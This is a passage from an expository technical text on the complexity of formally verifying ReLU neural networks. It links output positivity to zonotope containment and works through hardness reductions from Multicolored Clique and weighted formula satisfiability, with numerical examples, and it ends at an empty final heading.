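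The network has no biases, so halving x halves the output. If f is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. One can shift the network so that the center of any given ball takes the place of the origin. The shifted network then has a positive output inside the ball if it has one anywhere. The result therefore covers every input region that contains a ball, even one of lower dimension under mild conditions.

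| Proof | Input region | Hidden layers | Outputs | Reduction from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reluplex* (flawed) | unit cube | one | one per variable, plus one | 3-SAT |
| Weng and co-workers | changes to a given input | unlimited | one | Set Cover |
| Sälzer and Lange | unit cube | one | one | 3-SAT |
| Froese and colleagues | any region containing a ball | one | one | Positive Cut |

In the last proof, d is the number of vertices, so it also gives no information about small d.

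### Zonotopes and support functions

A bias-free network with one hidden layer adds up terms of the form v · max(0, w·x). If v is positive, this equals max(0, (vw)·x), so we can move the size of each output weight into the hidden layer and keep only its sign. Let g₁, …, g_p be the resulting weight vectors of the neurons with positive output weights, and h₁, …, h_q those of the neurons with negative ones. Then

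f(x) = Σ max(0, gᵢ·x) − Σ max(0, hⱼ·x).

The zonotope with generators g₁, …, g_p is the set of all sums λ₁g₁ + … + λ_p g_p with every λᵢ between 0 and 1. A single generator gives the line segment from the origin to its tip. The generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the unit square, and adding (1, 1) stretches the square along its diagonal into a hexagon. In general, a zonotope is the image of a p-dimensional cube under a linear map into d dimensions.

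The support function of a convex set records how far the set extends in each direction. For a direction x, it is the largest value of x·z among the points z of the set. For a zonotope, x·z equals λ₁(g₁·x) + … + λ_p(g_p·x), and we can choose each factor separately. The best choice is λᵢ = 1 if gᵢ·x is positive and λᵢ = 0 otherwise. The support function is therefore

max(0, g₁·x) + … + max(0, g_p·x),

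which is also the output of a ReLU network with these weights. The neurons that are on at x correspond to the generators with factor 1, and their sum is a point where the zonotope extends farthest in the direction x.

Let Z⁺ be the zonotope generated by g₁, …, g_p and Z⁻ the one generated by h₁, …, h_q. The network computes the support function of Z⁺ minus the support function of Z⁻.

### Why positivity is non-containment

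Froese and colleagues (2024) showed that f is positive somewhere exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. Both directions have short proofs.

Suppose first that f(x) > 0. Let z be a point of Z⁺ farthest in the direction x. Then x·z is larger than x·y for every point y of Z⁻, because the support function of Z⁺ is larger at x than that of Z⁻. So z is not in Z⁻, and Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻.

Now suppose that some point z of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻. Since Z⁻ is closed, bounded and convex, a hyperplane separates it from z, so some vector x perpendicular to the hyperplane satisfies x·z > x·y for every y in Z⁻. The support function of Z⁺ at x is at least x·z, and that of Z⁻ is smaller than x·z, so f(x) > 0.

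The second half also shows that a counterexample is, geometrically, the normal vector of a hyperplane that separates a point of Z⁺ from Z⁻.

Take the network

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Here Z⁺ is the unit square and Z⁻ is its diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The square doesn't fit inside the diagonal, so f must be positive somewhere. The direction x = (1, −1) separates the corner z = (1, 0) from the diagonal, since x·z is 1 while x·y is 0 for every point y of the diagonal. The network's output at (1, −1) is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

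Swapping the roles of the two zonotopes changes the sign of the network, which becomes

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂).

The diagonal lies inside the square, so this function is never positive. Numerically, the containment means that the positive part of a sum is at most the sum of the positive parts.

### Biases, regions and a robustness proof

Most real networks have biases, and most verification questions concern a limited region. Adding one dimension to the zonotope problem accommodates both. We add an input t and replace every bias b by b·t. Setting t = 1 gives back the original network. Because the new network has no biases, its output at (x, t) for positive t is t times the original network's output at x/t. An extra neuron max(0, −t) with a sufficiently large negative output weight prevents negative values of t from producing a positive output when the original network never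 produces one. The inequalities that define the region become penalty neurons in the same hidden layer.

For example, the two-sensor network computes |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, and we want to know whether an alarm can occur when both readings lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A penalty multiplier of 1 is large enough because moving one reading changes the gap by no more than the distance moved. The example also needs no separate penalty for negative t, which leaves seven neurons.

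| Neuron | Generator | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | (1, −1, 0) | Z⁺ |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁) | (−1, 1, 0) | Z⁺ |
| max(0, x₁ − 0.7t) | (1, 0, −0.7) | Z⁻ |
| max(0, 0.3t − x₁) | (−1, 0, 0.3) | Z⁻ |
| max(0, x₂ − 0.7t) | (0, 1, −0.7) | Z⁻ |
| max(0, 0.3t − x₂) | (0, −1, 0.3) | Z⁻ |
| 0.5 · max(0, t) | (0, 0, 0.5) | Z⁻ |

The two generators of Z⁺ point in opposite directions, so Z⁺ is just the segment from (−1, 1, 0) to (1, −1, 0). A convex set contains a segment if it contains both ends. The end (1, −1, 0) belongs to Z⁻ because

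(1, −1, 0) = (1, 0, −0.7) + (0, −1, 0.3) + 0.8 · (0, 0, 0.5),

and the other end works in the same way with the other two penalty generators. These two equations prove that no alarm can occur. The part of the last generator that remains unused, 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1, is exactly the safety margin, since the output never exceeds −0.1.

If the errors can reach 0.3, the readings lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the table become 0.8 and 0.2. To reach (1, −1, 0), we again have to use the full generators (1, 0, −0.8) and (0, −1, 0.2), whose sum is (1, −1, −0.6). The last generator can raise the third coordinate by at most 0.5, so the point lies outside Z⁻ and containment fails. The direction (0.8, 0.2, 1) separates the point from Z⁻. Its inner product with (1, −1, 0) is 0.6, while the support function of Z⁻ in that direction is 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is the output at the counterexample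 (0.8, 0.2).

### What carries over between the two problems

Every bias-free network with one hidden layer can be translated into a pair of zonotopes, and vice versa. The translation only rescales and sorts vectors. It keeps the dimension d and turns each neuron into one generator, so algorithms and hardness results that depend on d apply to both verification and zonotope containment.

Kulmburg and Althoff had already proved in 2021 that zonotope containment is coNP-hard. Since positivity is equivalent to non-containment, their theorem implies that positivity is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues acknowledge this but consider their own reduction from Positive Cut more direct. Conversely, because positivity is NP-complete, non-containment is NP-complete and containment is coNP-complete.

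The triangle from the cut example illustrates the hard instances. Z⁺ is the segment from (−3, 3, 0) to (3, −3, 0), given by the edge with weight 3. The other two edges give the parallelogram Z⁻ of points a · (1, 0, −1) + b · (0, 1, −1) with a and b between −2 and 2. Reaching (3, −3, 0) would require a = 3, so Z⁻ does not contain Z⁺. Z⁺ extends further than Z⁻ in the direction (1, 0, 0), which also describes the positive cut that separates vertex 1 from the rest. If the weight were 2 instead of 3, the segment would just fit and no cut would be positive.

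Such a small case is easy, but the difficulty of larger ones depends heavily on how we describe the shapes. We can describe a polytope (a bounded shape with flat sides) by listing either its corners or the inequalities that bound it. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) review the known results on containment in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. Deciding containment takes polynomial time for three of the four combinations of inner and outer descriptions. It is coNP-complete in the fourth, where inequalities describe the inner polytope and corners describe the outer one.

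A zonotope's description lists neither its corners nor its inequalities. If we had the corners of Z⁺, we could test each one with a linear program that looks for suitable factors for Z⁻'s generators. If we had the inequalities for Z⁻, checking that a·z ≤ b for every z in Z⁺ would be even easier, because the support function of Z⁺ directly gives the largest value of a·z. But both lists can be very long. In ten dimensions, a zonotope with 20 generators can have 524,288 corners and 335,920 flat sides.

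Testing the corners of Z⁺ is still useful when Z⁺ has few generators. Every corner is a sum of some of the p generators, so at most 2^p linear programs are enough, however large d and q are. In the network, a verifier only has to split cases on the neurons with positive output weights. Once it has fixed which of them are on, the output is a concave function that linear programming can maximize. A network with 1000 hidden neurons, of which only ten have positive output weights, needs at most 1024 linear programs.

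The size of a violation doesn't carry over as directly. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, measure it by the smallest factor r by which the outer zonotope must be scaled about its center to contain the inner one. Containment holds exactly when r is at most 1. If both zonotopes are centered at the origin, r is the largest ratio of the inner zonotope's support function to the outer one's. The network instead computes the difference of the two support functions. A method that approximates r, such as Sadraddini and Tedrake's fast but incomplete linear programming test, therefore doesn't automatically approximate the network's maximum output.

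### Containment in control and robotics

Control engineers were interested in zonotope containment long before anyone connected it to neural networks. Sadraddini and Tedrake describe a typical use, in which the inner set contains all states that a machine can reach and the outer set contains the states where it is supposed to end up. If the inner set depends on the controller's settings, engineers can design the controller by finding settings that make the inner set fit inside the outer one. Kulmburg and colleagues also mention fault detection and conformance checking as applications.

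Zonotopes are convenient for such calculations because the most common operations are simple. Applying a linear map to a zonotope means applying it to each generator, and adding an independent disturbance means appending the disturbance's generators to the list. Control engineers usually write a zonotope as a center plus generators with factors between −1 and 1, but this makes little difference. Doubling the generators and shifting the center gives a zonotope with factors between 0 and 1, moved by some vector s. To move the inner zonotope by s, we can append s to its list of generators and −s to the outer zonotope's list, because max(0, s·x) − max(0, −s·x) equals s·x.

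Invariant sets show why the containment test matters. Suppose a heating controller halves the deviation from the desired temperature every minute, and drafts then change the temperature by up to 1 degree. If the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, it will be at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, and therefore after every later minute. With several state variables, a matrix A replaces the factor 0.5. A zonotope Z is invariant if it contains every state that can result from applying A to a point of Z and adding a possible disturbance. If Z contains only safe states, one successful containment test therefore proves that the system stays safe whenever it starts in Z.

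The outer set in this test is Z, which the engineer knows only by its generators, so the easy method for sets given by inequalities doesn't apply. The same kind of test arises in reachability analysis, which computes the possible states step by step and can stop once a new set lies inside one it has already covered.

The dimension d here is the number of state variables, which is often small, so a fixed-parameter algorithm would help control engineers as much as people who verify networks. The translation preserves d, so such an algorithm exists for one problem exactly when it exists for the other. In 2026, Froese and colleagues proved that non-containment is W[1]-hard in d, which is strong evidence that neither problem has such an algorithm.

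## Why small input dimension is not enough: the reduction from clique

In their 2025 note, Froese and colleagues asked whether three problems are FPT with respect to d: positivity with one hidden layer, zonotope containment, and maximizing a norm over a zonotope. Norm maximization needed a separate proof. They mention signal processing and political analysis among the fields where such zonotope problems arise.

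In a September 2025 preprint, later published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Froese and colleagues proved that positivity with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard with respect to d, even if all biases are zero. Zonotope non-containment is therefore W[1]-hard too. Unless FPT = W[1], no exact verifier for these networks runs in 2^d · n² steps, or even in 2^(2^d) · N^100 steps.

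Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves either problem in ρ(d) · N^o(d) time, for any function ρ. So the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d, as it does when a verifier lists all the cells.

### One input for each color

The proof is a reduction from Multicolored Clique. In this problem, each vertex of a graph has one of k colors, and the task is to decide whether the graph contains a clique with exactly one vertex of each color.

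Multicolored Clique is as hard as finding an ordinary clique of size k. Given an uncolored graph, we make k copies of each vertex, one in each color, and join two copies of different colors if an edge joins the original vertices. Since no edge joins two copies of the same vertex, a multicolored clique comes from k different vertices of the original graph. k doesn't change, so the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to k. Under ETH, no algorithm solves it in ρ(k) · |V|^o(k) time, where |V| is the number of vertices.

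The reduction turns the colored graph into a network with k inputs, one for each color. Each vertex has a numeric label, and setting a color's input to the label of one of its vertices selects that vertex. The output reaches a certain value only if the selected vertices form a clique.

In the 3-SAT proofs, each input represented one true-or-false variable, so a formula with m variables needed m inputs. But an input is a real number, so it can also select one vertex from any number of vertices. The reduction from clique therefore needs only k inputs, one for each vertex of the clique. The size of the graph affects the number of neurons and the size of the biases, but not the input dimension d.

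### Labels whose sums identify edges

One hidden layer can easily check that an input is close to a label, because a few neurons can produce a spike there. Checking an edge is harder because it involves two inputs. One hidden layer can't test for an edge with an isolated bump in the plane, centered on the point whose coordinates are the two labels, because the output bends along the entire line where a neuron switches on or off.

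However, it can produce a ridge along a line where x₁ + x₂ is constant. Froese and colleagues therefore test only the sum of the two inputs. This works if the sum of two labels determines which two vertices they belong to.

Consecutive numbers would not work as labels. Suppose the red vertices are labelled 1 and 2, the blue ones 3 and 4, and the green ones 5 and 6, and the edges join 1 to 4, 2 to 5, and 3 to 5. The edge sums are 5, 7 and 8. Vertices 2, 3 and 5 have the same pairwise sums, so they would pass every test, although no edge joins 2 and 3 and the graph has no triangle.

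A Sidon set avoids such coincidences: it is a set of positive integers in which all sums of two elements are different, including sums of an element with itself. A greedy construction starts with 1 and repeatedly adds the smallest number that creates no coincidence. After 1 and 2, the number 3 is ruled out because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2, so the next element is 4. The numbers 5, 6 and 7 are ruled out too, and the sequence continues with 8, 13 and 21.

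When m labels are needed, every greedy label is at most m³. A number can cause a coincidence only if it equals a + b − c or (a + b)/2 for some earlier labels a, b and c, and there are fewer than m³ such numbers. For 1000 vertices, each label has at most 30 binary digits. The powers of two also form a Sidon set, but the largest of 1000 such labels would have 1000 binary digits.

The vertices can be divided among the colors in any way. If all sums of two labels are different, the sums of a red and a blue label are also different.

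### Three neurons for every vertex and edge

For a vertex with label ω, the network contains a spike that is 1 at ω and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 on either side. If x is the input for the vertex's color, the spike is

max(0, 8(x − ω + 1/8)) − max(0, 16(x − ω)) + max(0, 8(x − ω − 1/8)).

For ω = 4, this becomes max(0, 8x − 31) − max(0, 16x − 64) + max(0, 8x − 33). As x increases, the first neuron switches on at x = 3.875 and the output rises with slope 8. At x = 4, where the output is 1, the second neuron switches on and changes the slope to −8. The output returns to 0 at x = 4.125, where the third neuron switches on and changes the slope to 0.

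For an edge whose endpoints have labels that add up to σ, the network contains a stripe with half-width 1/4. If x and y are the inputs for the colors of the two endpoints, the stripe is

max(0, 4(x + y − σ + 1/4)) − max(0, 8(x + y − σ)) + max(0, 4(x + y − σ − 1/4)).

The stripe is 1 where x + y = σ and 0 wherever x + y differs from σ by at least 1/4. Froese and colleagues also write the stripe case by case, but their formula for its rising side has −1/4 where it should have +1/4, which would make the stripe −1 just below its center line. Their formula in terms of neurons is correct, and the proof doesn't depend on the sign error.

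Let p_c(x_c) be the sum of all spikes for the vertices of color c, and let s_rl(x_r, x_l) be the sum of all stripes for the edges between colors r and l. The network computes

f(x) = Σ p_c(x_c) + Σ s_rl(x_r, x_l),

where the first sum runs over the k colors and the second over the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of colors. It has 3(|V| + |E|) hidden neurons, where |E| is the number of edges between different colors.

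### A graph with six vertices

For example, suppose a graph has three colors with two vertices each. The red vertices have labels 1 and 2, the blue ones 4 and 8, and the green ones 13 and 21. Edges join 1 to 4, 1 to 13, 4 to 13 and 2 to 8, so the edge sums are 5, 14, 17 and 10. The vertices 1, 4 and 13 form a triangle, which is a clique with one vertex of each color.

The network has three inputs and 3 · (6 + 4) = 30 hidden neurons. The table gives its output at four points.

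| Input (red, blue, green) | Spikes | Sums of pairs | Stripes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 13) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 5, 14, 17 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| (2, 8, 13) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 10, 15, 21 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 4 |
| (1.05, 4, 13) | 0.6 + 1 + 1 | 5.05, 14.05, 17 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 | 5.2 |
| (3.5, 6.5, 10.5) | 0 + 0 + 0 | 10, 14, 17 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |

The network reaches its maximum of 6 only at (1, 4, 13). In the second row, the inputs select three vertices with only one edge among them.

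The last row shows why the spikes are necessary. None of the three inputs is close to a label, yet every pair has the same sum as some edge. If we deleted the edge between 1 and 4, the graph would have no triangle, but all three stripes would still be 1 at this point. With the spikes included, the output there is only 3.

If we instead delete the edge between 1 and 13, whose endpoints sum to 14, we remove three neurons and the only triangle. At (1, 4, 13), the three spikes and two remaining stripes still give an output of 5, which is now the maximum.

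In the original example, the inputs with an output above 5 occupy very little space. Near (1, 4, 13), the output falls by at least 8 times the sum of the three distances from the labels, so that sum must be less than 1/8 for the output to stay above 5. If each input ranges from 0 to 21, fewer than one in 3.5 million points are that close. Someone who tested a million random points would probably find none.

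### Why the maximum drops by at least one

In general, there are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 functions p_c and s_rl. The maximum of f is T if the graph has a multicolored clique, and at most T − 1 otherwise.

All of these functions lie between 0 and 1. The spikes for any one color don't overlap, because their labels are different integers and each spike extends only 1/8 from its label. The stripes for any one pair of colors don't overlap either, because the edge sums are also different integers. The output therefore never exceeds T.

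Suppose that the graph has a multicolored clique, and set each input to the label of the clique's vertex in that color. Every input is then at the top of a spike. For every pair of colors, an edge joins the two selected vertices, so the sum of the two inputs lies on the center line of a stripe. All T functions therefore equal 1, and the output is T.

For the other direction, suppose that f(x) > T − 1 at some point x. Then all T functions are positive at x, since if one were 0, the sum would be at most T − 1. Because p_c is positive, the input x_c lies within 1/8 of the label of exactly one vertex of color c. We call this vertex v_c and its label ω_c.

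It remains to show that an edge joins v_r and v_l for any two colors r and l. The sum x_r + x_l differs from ω_r + ω_l by less than 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. Because s_rl is positive, x_r + x_l also lies within 1/4 of some edge sum σ. So σ and ω_r + ω_l differ by less than 1/2. Both are integers, so they are equal. In a Sidon set, only one pair of labels has this sum, so the edge with sum σ joins v_r and v_l. The selected vertices therefore form a clique.

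Froese and colleagues obtain an instance of positivity by subtracting T − 1 from the output, which gives g(x) = f(x) − (T − 1). The maximum of g is 1 if the graph has a multicolored clique and at most 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the output bias is −5.

This network has input dimension k, and constructing it takes polynomial time. This proves that positivity is W[1]-hard with respect to d. The reduction also gives another proof of NP-hardness, since Multicolored Clique is NP-hard.

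### Removing the biases

The equivalence with zonotope containment applies only to networks without biases, but every neuron in the clique network has a bias. Froese and colleagues remove the biases by homogenization, which adds an input y that multiplies every bias, as in the earlier conversion from verification to containment. Setting y = 1 gives the original network.

In the example, the correct replacement for the output bias −5 is −5|y|, which takes two extra neurons because |y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y). Using −5y would fail for negative y. At x = (0, 0, 0) and y = −1, all spikes and stripes are 0, so the output would be 5 for every graph with three colors, with or without a clique. The earlier conversion penalized negative values of the extra input, and using −5|y| instead of −5y likewise adds a penalty of 10 · max(0, −y).

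Using |y| for the output bias is still not enough for every network. For example,

max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1)

is never positive and has no output bias. Its homogenization is max(0, x) − max(0, x + y), which equals 1 at x = 1 and y = −1. A negative y reverses the sign of each hidden bias, and this can create a positive output that the original network never had.

The clique network avoids this problem because the three neurons of each spike or stripe cancel out if we leave out the maxima. For a spike,

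8(x − ω + 1/8) − 16(x − ω) + 8(x − ω − 1/8) = 0.

Let h(x, y) be the output of the homogenized network. If we change the signs of x and y together, the argument z of each neuron becomes −z. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the output changes by the weighted sum of the arguments z. The weighted terms cancel within each group of three, and |y| stays the same, so h(−x, −y) = h(x, y).

Together with the usual scaling of bias-free networks, this symmetry gives

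h(x, y) = |y| · g(x/y)

for every y other than zero. At y = 0, each spike becomes max(0, 8x) − max(0, 16x) + max(0, 8x), which is zero for every x, and the same happens to the stripes. So h is positive somewhere exactly when g is. The homogenized network has k + 1 inputs and two more neurons than the original.

For networks without biases, the hardness result also holds for small input regions, by the same scaling and shifting as in the proof that used Positive Cut. The problem therefore remains W[1]-hard when the inputs are restricted to a small ball around a given point, as in a robustness question.

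The same network also resolves whether deciding surjectivity is FPT in d for one hidden layer, a question Froese and colleagues asked in the 2024 paper. Without biases, a network is surjective exactly when it has both a positive and a negative output. At x = 0 and y = 1, h outputs −(T − 1), which is negative for k ≥ 2. So h is surjective exactly when it has a positive output, and deciding surjectivity is W[1]-hard too.

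### The graph as two zonotopes

The neurons of the homogenized network become the generators of two zonotopes Z⁺ and Z⁻ in k + 1 dimensions, and a multicolored clique exists exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. Each spike or stripe has two neurons with positive output weights and one with a negative output weight, so Z⁺ has 2(|V| + |E|) generators and Z⁻ has |V| + |E| + 2, including two from |y|. In the example, Z⁺ has 20 generators and Z⁻ has 12, in four dimensions.

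The vertex with label 1 contributes (8, 0, 0, −7) and (8, 0, 0, −9) to Z⁺ and (16, 0, 0, −16) to Z⁻. The last vector is the sum of the other two, so this vertex adds a parallelogram to Z⁺ but only the parallelogram's diagonal to Z⁻. The other two corners of the parallelogram lie one unit above and one unit below the diagonal's midpoint along the last axis. Every other vertex and every edge also contributes a parallelogram to Z⁺ and its diagonal to Z⁻.

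The two remaining generators of Z⁻, (0, 0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 0, −5), compensate for this by extending it by 5 in both directions along the last axis. Whether this is enough depends on how the parallelograms combine.

In the example, it isn't quite enough. The direction (1, 4, 13, 1) comes from the clique, with y = 1 appended. The farthest point of Z⁺ in this direction is the sum of the six generators that have a positive inner product with it, one for each vertex and each edge of the triangle.

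| Source | Generator |
|---|---|
| vertex 1 | (8, 0, 0, −7) |
| vertex 4 | (0, 8, 0, −31) |
| vertex 13 | (0, 0, 8, −103) |
| edge with sum 5 | (4, 4, 0, −19) |
| edge with sum 14 | (4, 0, 4, −55) |
| edge with sum 17 | (0, 4, 4, −67) |
| total | (16, 16, 16, −282) |

The inner product of the total (16, 16, 16, −282) with (1, 4, 13, 1) is 16 + 64 + 208 − 282 = 6. None of the diagonals has a positive inner product with this direction, so the largest inner product over Z⁻ is 5, which comes from (0, 0, 0, 5) alone. The total therefore lies outside Z⁻. After we delete the edge with sum 14, Z⁻ contains all of Z⁺.

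### Why the time bound is tight

W[1]-hardness would follow from any reduction in which d is bounded by a function of k, even d = 2^k. The bound on the exponent requires a stronger limit on d, which this reduction meets because d = k + 1.

Suppose a verifier decided positivity in ρ(d) · N^√d steps. The network for a graph with |V| vertices has at most on the order of |V|² neurons, each with at most |V| + 1 input weights, and the weights and biases have few digits, so N is below |V|⁴ for large graphs. Running the verifier on this network would solve Multicolored Clique in about ρ(k + 1) · |V|^(4√(k + 1)) steps. Since 4√(k + 1) grows more slowly than k, this would contradict ETH. By the same calculation, ETH rules out every other exponent that grows more slowly than d.

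A reduction with more inputs would give a weaker result. If it used a separate input for each pair of colors, for example to select an edge, d would be at least k(k − 1)/2. A running time with exponent √d would then have an exponent of about 0.7k, which ETH doesn't rule out. The Sidon labels make these extra inputs unnecessary because the two inputs that select the vertices already determine the edge.

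Other hardness proofs in computational geometry also use the dimension as the parameter. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026), several of them place special points on the two-dimensional unit sphere and embed these "scaffolding" sets into higher dimensions. The hardness proof for positivity needs only integers on a line, with one line for each color.

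The lower bound matches the n^d · poly(N) running time of the region-enumeration algorithm for one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues describe a slightly faster method for containment, which tests each corner of the inner zonotope with a linear program. Since a zonotope with n generators in d dimensions has on the order of n^(d−1) corners, this takes n^(d−1) · poly(N) steps. Under ETH, both methods have the best possible exponent up to a constant factor.

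Like other hardness results for positivity, the lower bound applies to verification in general. It also applies to deeper networks, since extra layers can pass a value on unchanged.

All these bounds describe growth as d increases and don't give a minimum exponent for any particular d. For example, the collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* have five inputs, and an algorithm that takes n² steps for d = 5 would be consistent with the theorem.

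### What remains open

The constant factor in the exponent could still make a large practical difference. Froese and colleagues ask whether some algorithm solves these problems in about n^(cd) steps for a constant c below 1. With n = 1000 and d = 6, n^d is 10^18, while n^(d/2) is 10^9.

The clique reduction can't exclude c = 1/2 because its instances are too easy. If k is even, we can pair off the vertices of a clique of size k into k/2 edges that share no endpoints, so we can find the clique by trying all sets of k/2 edges. This takes at most |E|^(k/2) attempts, which is fewer than n^(d/2) because the network has more than 3|E| neurons. Region enumeration can also be wasteful on such networks. In the six-vertex example, thirty planes in three dimensions can make up to 4,526 cells, but there are only eight ways to choose one vertex of each color.

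A proof that c can't be less than 1 would therefore need harder instances, and probably a stronger assumption than ETH. ETH implies that the exponent for clique grows in proportion to k, but it doesn't give the constant factor.

The exact place of positivity in the W-hierarchy is also unknown. For one hidden layer, the problem is in W[P], but Froese and colleagues don't know whether it is W[2]-hard or whether it belongs to W[t] for some fixed t. The circuits that define W[t] can have at most t large gates on any path, and it isn't obvious how they could add up the outputs of n neurons and compare the total with zero.

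As a first step, the paper suggests studying a related hierarchy whose circuits may use threshold gates, which output true when enough of their inputs are true. Level t of this hierarchy, Th[t], contains W[t]. A proof that positivity is W[2]-hard would strengthen the evidence against an FPT algorithm. If positivity were instead shown to be in W[1], it would be equivalent to clique under parameterized reductions.

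## How depth raises the difficulty

The lower bound for one hidden layer also applies to deeper networks, but Froese and colleagues prove stronger bounds for greater depth in the September 2026 version of their paper. For every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, positivity for ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. The clique reduction is the case ℓ = 2, which has one hidden layer. Two hidden layers give W[2]-hardness, and three give W[3]-hardness.

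### Formulas with several levels

The proof for deeper networks starts from logical formulas instead of graphs. A formula is t-normalized if it is an AND of ORs of ANDs and so on, with t levels. The gates can have any number of inputs, so the weft can be as large as t. The problem is to decide whether setting exactly k variables to true can satisfy the formula. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows showed that this problem is W[t]-hard with respect to k. It remains W[t]-hard when t is even and no variable is negated, and when t is odd and every variable is negated.

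Dominating set gives a small example with t = 2. Suppose six villages lie along a road, and we want to build fire stations in two of them so that every village has a station of its own or one next door. If zᵢ means that village i gets a station, the formula is

(z₁ or z₂) and (z₁ or z₂ or z₃) and (z₂ or z₃ or z₄) and (z₃ or z₄ or z₅) and (z₄ or z₅ or z₆) and (z₅ or z₆).

A station serves at most three villages, so the only solution is to build in villages 2 and 5.

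### The network for even levels

The network has k inputs, and the value of each input is the index of one variable to set to true. In the example, the input (2, 5) stands for stations in villages 2 and 5.

The first hidden layer decodes the inputs. For every input and every variable i, three neurons produce the same spike as in the clique reduction, but centered on i. The variables can be labeled 1 to n instead of with elements of a Sidon set, because no later step depends on the sum of two inputs. With two inputs and six variables, this layer has 36 neurons.

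The second hidden layer computes the innermost ORs. For each OR, let T be the sum of all spikes that belong to its variables. Two neurons compute

max(0, T) − max(0, T − 1),

which equals T up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. The output layer adds up the values of the m ORs and subtracts m − 1, so that the result is 1 if all of them are 1. In the example, it subtracts 5.

| Input | Values of the six ORs | Output |
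|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| (2, 5.01) | 1, 1, 1, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.76 |
| (2, 4) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1 |

The last row shows why the network needs a second hidden layer. Stations in villages 2 and 3 serve the six villages 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 times. These counts add up to 6, as they do for the correct solution, so without the cap at 1 the output would be 1 even though two villages have no station serving them. Applying the cap means taking a maximum of a sum of maxima, which a single hidden layer can't do directly.

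If the output is positive, the inputs give a solution. Since no OR value exceeds 1, the total can exceed m − 1 only if every OR is positive. Every OR then contains a variable whose label lies within 1/8 of some input. Each input is that close to at most one label, so there are at most k such variables, and setting them to true satisfies the formula. If there are fewer than k, we can set more variables to true until there are k, because this can't make a formula without negations false.

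For larger even t, further hidden layers compute the remaining levels. An AND of m values with sum T takes two neurons,

max(0, T − m + 1) − max(0, T − m),

and is positive only if all m values are. The next layer computes ORs again, and so on. The outermost AND doesn't need a hidden layer, since we only want to know whether the output is positive. A formula with t levels therefore leads to t hidden layers, one for decoding and t − 1 for the inner levels, which makes ℓ = t + 1.

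Froese and colleagues call this proof conceptually much simpler than the one for a single hidden layer. In the clique reduction, decoding the inputs uses up the only hidden layer, so the network has to recognize edges from sums of labels. Here, the later layers evaluate the formula directly. As in the clique reduction, homogenization removes all biases but adds one input.

### What odd levels need in addition

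For odd t, the hard formulas contain only negated variables, so setting fewer variables to true makes them easier to satisfy. An input halfway between two labels would set no variable to true, and two equal inputs would set only one, so either could produce a false solution. The network therefore also checks that every input is close to a label and that no two inputs represent the same variable. The second check computes min(1, |x − y|) for each pair of inputs x and y, using three neurons per pair.

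The thresholds also have to be sharper. If a spike has height 0.5, both the variable and its negation are half true. Froese and colleagues set ε = 1/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of inputs to any OR, and let an AND be positive only if each of its inputs exceeds 1 − ε. For M = 3, an OR then counts as true only if its inputs add up to more than 3/4, so at least one of them exceeds 1/4. An innermost AND that contains a false literal stays below 1/4, so several nearly false values can't combine into a true one.

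### What a higher level says about running time

Hardness for a higher level of the W-hierarchy doesn't imply a longer running time. For every fixed depth ℓ, the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out algorithms that run in N^o(d) time, the same lower bound as for one hidden layer. Listing all regions of a network with three hidden layers takes on the order of n^(3d) steps, but the lower bound still allows an algorithm that takes only N^d steps at every depth. Proving that the exponent must grow with depth as well as with d requires networks whose number of layers increases with k.

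### Reading several numbers from one input

The formula network has one input for each of the k variables that it sets to true. A single real number can replace these inputs if its digits are the variables' labels. For example, if a formula has n = 10 variables, now labelled 0 to 9, and k = 3 of them should be true, the input x = 472 represents variables 4, 7 and 2.

To read the digits, the network uses approximate step functions. The step at b is

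max(0, 2(x − b + 1/2)) − max(0, 2(x − b)),

which is 0 up to b − 1/2, rises to 1 at b, and stays at 1. The number of steps that x has passed gives the digit. The first hidden layer has steps at 100, 200 and so on up to 900, and 472 has passed four of them. Subtracting 400 leaves 72 for the second layer, which has steps at 10, 20, …, 90.

| Hidden layer | Number to read | Steps passed | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
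| 1 | 472 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 4 |
| 2 | 72 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |

Each digit layer needs 18 neurons for its nine steps and a few more to pass on x and the digits already found. The subtractions are linear, so they can be included in the next layer's weights and don't need layers of their own. The three digits then enter the formula network. With k digit layers, t hidden layers for the formula and one output layer, the whole network has ℓ = k + t + 1 layers.

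The digits are reliable only when x is a whole number. At x = 399.75, the step at 400 has risen only halfway, so the first digit is 3.5. This leaves 49.75 for the second layer, and the remaining digits are 4.5 and 4.5. Fractional digits can't cause a false "yes", because if the formula has no solution with k true variables, the formula network isn't positive for any real inputs, including 3.5, 4.5 and 4.5. If there is a solution, the digits of some whole number x encode it.

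### Hardness with a single input

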